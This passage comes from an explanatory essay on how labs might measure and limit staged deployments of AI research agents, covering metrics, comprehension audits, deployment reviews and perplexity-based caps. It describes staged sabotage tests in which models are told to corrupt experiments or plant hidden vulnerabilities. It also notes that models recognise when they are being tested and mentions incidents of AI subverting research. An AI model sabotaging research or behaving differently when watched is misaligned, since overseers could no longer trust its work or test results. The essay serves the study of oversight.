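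Deploying agents in stages takes time, which is a problem for a company that thinks its competitors aren't doing the same. It also controls only the number of agents. If the lab replaces the model halfway through, the earlier stages will have tested a different model.

### Fourteen measurements and when they move

A lab needs to decide what to measure at each stage. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) proposes fourteen metrics, grouped by how a lab would collect them, and describes two kinds of capability test as leading indicators. The table sorts all fourteen metrics by when each would probably change.

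| Metric | When it moves |
|---|---|
| AI's scores on tests of AI research | Leading, available before deployment |
| Trials comparing people, AI, and mixed teams | Leading, available before deployment |
| Share of staged sabotage that the lab's oversight catches | Leading, available before deployment |
| Tests for misaligned behaviour | Leading, available before deployment |
| List of actions that AI may take with or without approval | Leading, available before deployment |
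| How the lab divides its compute | Leading, and partly known in advance from plans |
| Compute's share of research spending | Leading, and partly known in advance from plans |
| Staff's views on AI use and productivity | Leading, but only once agents are at work |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Leading, but only once agents are at work |
| How researchers spend their time | Leading, but only once agents are at work |
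| Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given score | Lagging |
| Defects in AI's work, and how long they took to find | Lagging |
| Incidents in which AI subverted research | Lagging |
| Number of researchers and the spread of their performance | Lagging |

The sabotage test is especially useful before a deployment. The lab builds a sealed-off copy of its research environment and tells a model to ruin experiments, insert hidden vulnerabilities or manipulate results. It then counts how many of these attempts its normal oversight catches. If oversight catches 95%, and agents in a large deployment made 1,000 attempts, 50 would get through. The test can't show how often agents would attempt sabotage without instructions. The lab has to estimate that from tests for misaligned behaviour, but models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which can make the results misleading.

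Chan and colleagues suggest using software to track how researchers divide their day. This would record the hours spent on each task, which an inventory of tasks leaves out, but it would raise privacy concerns and miss any thinking done away from the computer. For high-stakes decisions, such as launching a large training run, staff could fill in a short survey when they sign off, reporting whether AI had proposed the options and whether anyone had changed its recommendation before adopting it.

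Some of the numbers are easy to misread. Headcount might rise for a while as automation increases, because AI makes each researcher more valuable until it can do the whole job. The compute needed for a given score may also fall for reasons that have little to do with AI.

Chan and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together. If AI takes part in more high-stakes decisions while defects in its work increase, that is much more worrying than either trend alone. Companies that don't want to publish this information could report it confidentially to governments, possibly as totals for the whole industry.

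### What value should stop the deployment?

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026), Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield object that none of these metrics has a value at which a lab must act. They make the same complaint about the records OpenAI and Anthropic published in September. Anthropic, for example, reports that Claude leads 26% of its research work, but hasn't set a percentage that would be too high. The companies' safety policies set thresholds for the pace of progress, but a lab can cross one without reaching any agreed limit on how it uses its agents.

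Bodkin and colleagues also call the metrics lagging. These metrics include scores on research tests, which Chan and colleagues call leading. The label depends on what you are trying to predict, because a model's score comes after the lab has trained the model but before the lab deploys thousands of copies.

Setting a trigger value is hard. Bodkin and colleagues cite interviews with 25 AI researchers, one of whom said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger that prompted it. To avoid this problem, Bodkin and colleagues propose testing whether people still understand the research.

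In a comprehension audit, independent auditors choose an important piece of work, such as a completed experiment or a change to how the lab trains its models. The people responsible then explain it without help from AI, much as a student defends a thesis. They must understand its design and behavior thoroughly and know the findings well, but they don't have to explain why a model behaves as it does if nobody in the field knows. The team can divide this knowledge among its members, as long as someone understands each key aspect.

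If the team fails, it stops developing that work and any release that depends on it until it has fixed the problem. The team can appeal. A unit that fails repeatedly would lose its permission to release anything, and the lab would have to withdraw the affected releases and add safeguards.

This proposal suits large groups of agents because one piece of work can include hundreds of agent runs, and whoever directed them and accepted the results is accountable for all of it. The proposal also responds to a change in how people work. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Bodkin and colleagues found that in leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code had increased while human reviewers were making fewer comments per line.

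The audits still depend on judgement, since an auditor has to decide what counts as adequate understanding. They also cover only a sample, so they can miss failures. If a team didn't understand a fifth of its work, ten randomly chosen audits would have an 89% chance of finding at least one failure, but the chance would fall to 40% if it didn't understand a twentieth. Passing an audit also isn't evidence that a deployment is safe in other respects, because a team could understand everything its agents had done even if those agents had sped up research to a dangerous degree.

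Audits examine finished work, so a lab can't use them to approve the first stage of a deployment. But it could require its teams to pass several audits at 256 agents before allowing 1,024.

### A review of the deployment or a limit on the model

In its November 2026 post *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI said a model must pass a review before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release. The company also introduced safety cases and a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

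The timing of the review is sensible, because once staff have a model, they can soon run thousands of copies of it as research agents. Rules that apply only to public releases would miss this internal use, and Bodkin and colleagues note that some recent incidents involved unreleased models. A review would be even more useful if it approved a specific number of agents and a list of permissions along with the model. Otherwise, a lab could get approval after a trial with 64 agents and then run 10,000.

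Being able to halt a deployment quickly helps with a stopping rule, but halting in thirty-five seconds makes little difference if nobody notices the problem for a month.

On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits would change over time, and a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Jakub Pachocki suggested perplexity as the measure. If a model always gives the correct next token a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10, and lower perplexity means better prediction.

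Perplexity is a definite number that a lab can calculate before it deploys anything, which answers part of Bodkin and colleagues' complaint. But it describes a model and doesn't depend on how many copies the lab runs. Two companies using the same model would be equally far from the limit, even if one had 1,000 agents and the other had 100,000.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thinks it would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. This is plausible because reinforcement learning can make agents more capable without improving their score.

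A proposal by Lifland and others, mentioned by Bodkin and colleagues, deals with the deployment more directly. It would cap the compute that labs may use for capabilities research and require a delay before a lab uses a new model for any AI research. The cap would limit how much the agents could experiment. The delay would give evaluators time to run pilots and sabotage tests, if the lab used the time for that.

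### Can anyone rule out an extreme acceleration?

Even a lab that used all these methods might not be able to rule out the most extreme outcome, in which AI research speeds itself up until progress is far beyond anyone's control. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) explains why in its report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The participants came from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Those with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress towards highly automated research or slower progress that would level off much earlier.

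The two groups made different assumptions about how AI research works, so the same evidence could fit both views. Evidence that AI has made coding much faster, for example, doesn't settle whether experiments will become the bottleneck. Toner and colleagues conclude that an extreme acceleration may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance. They also warn that such an acceleration could happen inside a company with few visible effects until the resulting systems began operating outside it.

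Their response is to collect better data anyway. At the time of the report, outsiders depended almost entirely on whatever companies chose to release, and the new laws on frontier AI didn't focus on signs of automated research. Companies have since released much more, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Tom Davidson wrote in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that METR's assessment had strongly shortened his forecast for full automation of AI research but only moderately raised his estimate of how likely an intelligence explosion was to follow. He thinks a doubling of the pace is enough to reject the strictest views of compute bottlenecks, under which extra labour would hardly have helped. But it doesn't rule out bottlenecks that become important somewhat later, which he had always found most plausible.

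Even the first part of that conclusion depends on data that Anthropic hasn't published. Davidson treats the speedup as the result of more research labour. If experiment compute grew too, as Tadepalli suspects, the doubling is weaker evidence of what happens when only labour grows.

Publishing how much compute went to experiments before and after the acceleration would help resolve this, as would controlled trials of real research with different numbers of agents and the same number of chips per agent. In the invented example, a trial with 1,024 agents would largely settle whether 10,000 agents would produce five or ten times as much as one. The result would apply only to the model tested, so if those agents helped build a better model, the lab would have to repeat the trials with the new one.
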